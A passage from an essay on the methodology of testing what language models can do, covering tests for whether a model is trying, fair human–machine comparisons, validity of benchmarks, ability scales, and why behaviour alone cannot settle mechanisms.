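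The discarding step can make a model look better than it is. If a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 two-option items and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 75%. A guessed answer stays the same under a paraphrase half the time and changes on an altered item half the time, so about a quarter of the guesses pass the test for trying. The researcher keeps about 63 items, and accuracy on those is 90%. The test would also discard Model E's answer about Dana, because that answer changed under paraphrase. Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict is less reliable when a model tries on only a narrow range of items. It is therefore essential to report how many outputs the test removed.

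Another objection concerns things a model never tries to do. If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers raised the same problem for human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin can use a solution from that literature and require that some action be practically available to the model and lead to success if taken. They measure availability by the probability the model gives to outputs that count as the action.

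It can also be unclear which task a model is trying to do. A model that takes "older" to mean "born later" will answer "Maya" on every paraphrase of the original item and "Dana" on the altered one. It passes the test for trying, so it seems to attempt the intended task and fail each time, but its answers also fit a model that succeeds at naming the younger person. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour leaves such questions open and that answering them may require looking inside the model.

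Their account doesn't settle whether Model E has the capability. If a few examples in the prompt made it answer all versions correctly, and it passed the test for trying, it would have the capability despite its earlier failures. Evaluators would still have to check that the examples had not taught it the method, as the ones given to Chinchilla may have done.

### Fair comparisons with people

Psychologists often have to decide whether a failure reflects a missing capacity or a poor test. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this example to argue for "species-fair" tests, which allow for the limits of each kind of mind.

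He describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, all with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine a human limit. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. When researchers passed the images through a model of the retina first, the changes that still fooled the networks also tended to fool people who saw the picture briefly.
- Give people a machine's limit. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the networks' own labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict.
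- Give each a suitable version of the task. People's recognition of a cropped image drops sharply below a certain size, while networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. Networks showed the sharp drop too when researchers chose the crops to suit them.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in tests of language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, the mistake Firestone warns about. The other is to dismiss a success because the model reached it differently from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, added two numbers by combining something like remembered sums with a separate calculation. If such a method gives the right total for any pair of numbers in the range, its strangeness seems a poor reason to deny that it is addition.

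Critics can reply that an unfamiliar method is often a shortcut. The best way to tell is to check how widely the method works. Claude Sonnet 4's digit-sorting rule for finding the middle colour fails when the digits appear in a different order, so it is a poor method for a person or a model. Whether a method resembles a human one matters only if the study claims that the model thinks as people do.

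*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a related bias, "anthropofabulation", or scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. On the 192 false-belief passages, people answered correctly about 83% of the time. If any error proved that a model cannot reason about beliefs, it would prove the same about many of the people who took the test.

### Can every failure be excused?

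If a defender can always blame the prompt, the format or the wording, no result could count against a claim that a model has some capacity. These excuses therefore need to be tested too. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might only be because of the shape of their vocal tract. To test this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. As Firestone points out, removing the suspected obstacle strengthened the conclusion that he lacked the capacity.

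Firestone's machine case is a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks, which were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The task was simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so no obvious constraint explained the failure. But in 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks of a newer type could learn the relation and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar images. The earlier failure was evidence about the networks in the 2018 study and their training, and Firestone had limited his conclusion to them.

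*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to test an excuse with numbers. The researcher lists the prerequisites of a task and measures success under three conditions:

natural capability = P(success | no prerequisites supplied)

intrinsic capability = P(success | correct prerequisites supplied)

resilience capability = P(success | false prerequisites supplied)

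This method would suit the dispute over analogies with scrambled alphabets. Webb and colleagues attributed the models' failures to trouble locating a letter's successor. A researcher could supply the successor of every letter in the prompt. If accuracy rose, for example from 45% to 75%, their explanation would have some support, and if it stayed at 45%, the explanation would fail. The researcher could also supply false successors to test whether the model was using the information. The researcher must not supply so much that nothing is left to test, as would happen if the prompt for Model E stated that Dana was older than Maya.

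Sceptics can likewise explain away successes by attributing every right answer to memorisation or some unknown shortcut. They too should name the shortcut and predict an item on which it would fail.

### Does the test measure the capacity?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin list several kinds of evidence for it. The items should look like a sensible test of the capacity (face validity), agree with other tests of it (convergent validity) and differ enough from tests of other capacities (divergent validity). If the aim is to predict how the model will behave in use, the items should also resemble the situations in which it will be used (ecological validity).

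False-belief stories look like a test of understanding minds (face validity), but in language models they may not measure it separately from other abilities (divergent validity). One model used many of the same attention heads to handle beliefs, photographs and Python lists that were out of date. If scores on all three rose and fell together across many models, the stories would be a better test of tracking outdated information than of understanding minds.

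Accuracy also depends on which items a test happens to include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) by placing items and models on common scales. They rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, including verbal comprehension, attention and knowledge, and on how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the written rating guides, and people checked a sample. A model's ability on a scale then depends on how its success changes as the demand rises. A simple curve of this kind is:

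P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the item's demand, θ is the model's ability, and a sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the model succeeds half the time. A model with θ = 3 and a = 1.5 will score about 73% on a test split evenly between items at levels 1 and 3, and about 27% on one split evenly between levels 3 and 5. Its ability is 3 in both cases, even though the two accuracies look like the results of different models.

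The ratings can also reveal auxiliary demands, which are abilities an item requires but wasn't meant to test. If an item requires little reasoning about beliefs but close attention to detail, failing it is weak evidence that a model reasons poorly about beliefs. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often include such demands. They also propose asking how much language models reason instead of whether they can. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account by one of the institutions involved, adds that the scales can be used to predict a model's performance on new tasks.

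These benefits depend on the choice of scales, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such classification reflects a culture. The scales can also miss important details. Two false-belief stories that differ only in whether they use the verb "thinks" would probably get very similar ratings, yet that verb changed many models' answers.

### Four claims a study can make

Some disputes about what a model can do arise because one side claims that it sometimes succeeds and the other replies that it often fails, though both can be right. The table separates four claims that need different evidence.

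| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success is possible | A right answer that guessing, memorisation or a hint in the prompt cannot plausibly explain | Guessing would succeed about as often |
| Success is reliable | Many runs of the same item, with a success rate above a threshold chosen in advance | The answer is often wrong on repeated runs |
| Success generalises | New items, paraphrases and altered items from a family chosen in advance | Accuracy drops on versions that should be no harder |
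| Success comes from a particular mechanism | Changes inside the model that alter its answers as the explanation predicts | The answers stay the same after the researcher removes the supposed mechanism |

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to show only that models can follow the rules of fictional languages. They described the rules in plain English, without examples, and designed them so that correct outputs would go against common patterns in ordinary text. They ran each model 50 times per rule at temperature 0.7, and some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a complex translation. Even one such match is strong evidence that a model can do the task, because guessing would almost never produce it, whereas guessing gets a two-option question right about half the time.

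They also conclude that the models formed abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. This goes beyond the claim that success is possible, because it concerns how the models succeeded. The results make simple word associations an unlikely explanation for the exact matches but don't show what the models did instead, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's probability of success. Success is practically impossible below a tiny threshold ε and reliable above a higher threshold δ. Between the two, a right answer may be luck. Showing that a model's success rate is above a high threshold takes many runs. Getting 20 right answers out of 20 establishes only that the rate is above about 86%, with 95% confidence. Establishing a rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59 right answers in a row.

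Model E's results support only the claim that it is fairly reliable at completing one wording of one item. This success did not extend to the same item asked as a question or paraphrased. Its six right answers in 20 runs are not further evidence of ability, since a model guessing between two names would usually get more right. These results also don't show how it arrived at "Dana".

### Why behaviour cannot settle the mechanism

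In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length by lookup alone. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is.

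The same reasoning applies to any finite test. Any set of answers a model gives could also come from a table that lists them, or from many rules that agree on the tested items and differ elsewhere. Adding items rules out some of these alternatives, but never all of them.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. His argument about what intelligence is only requires that the machine be conceivable, but the size problem matters a great deal for research on real models, whose storage is limited. For example, with ten fixed names, Jiang and Zhai's ordering items allow 10! orders of the people, 9! orders of the comparisons and 2^9 ways to choose the comparisons' directions, or about 670 trillion versions. A model with 9 billion parameters cannot store a separate answer to each, so if it does well on a random sample, it must be using something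 more compact than a table of answers.

That could still be a shortcut, such as finding the one comparison that mentions the person at the end of the line. Behavioural tests can rule out this shortcut with questions about people in the middle. But they cannot distinguish between two methods that give the same answers in every condition, a limit that Harding and Sharadin accept for their own test. To tell such methods apart, a researcher has to intervene inside the model, as Sahin and colleagues did when they transferred a signal from photographs to beliefs. Even then, someone has to decide whether the mechanism they find counts as the capacity, which no experiment can settle.
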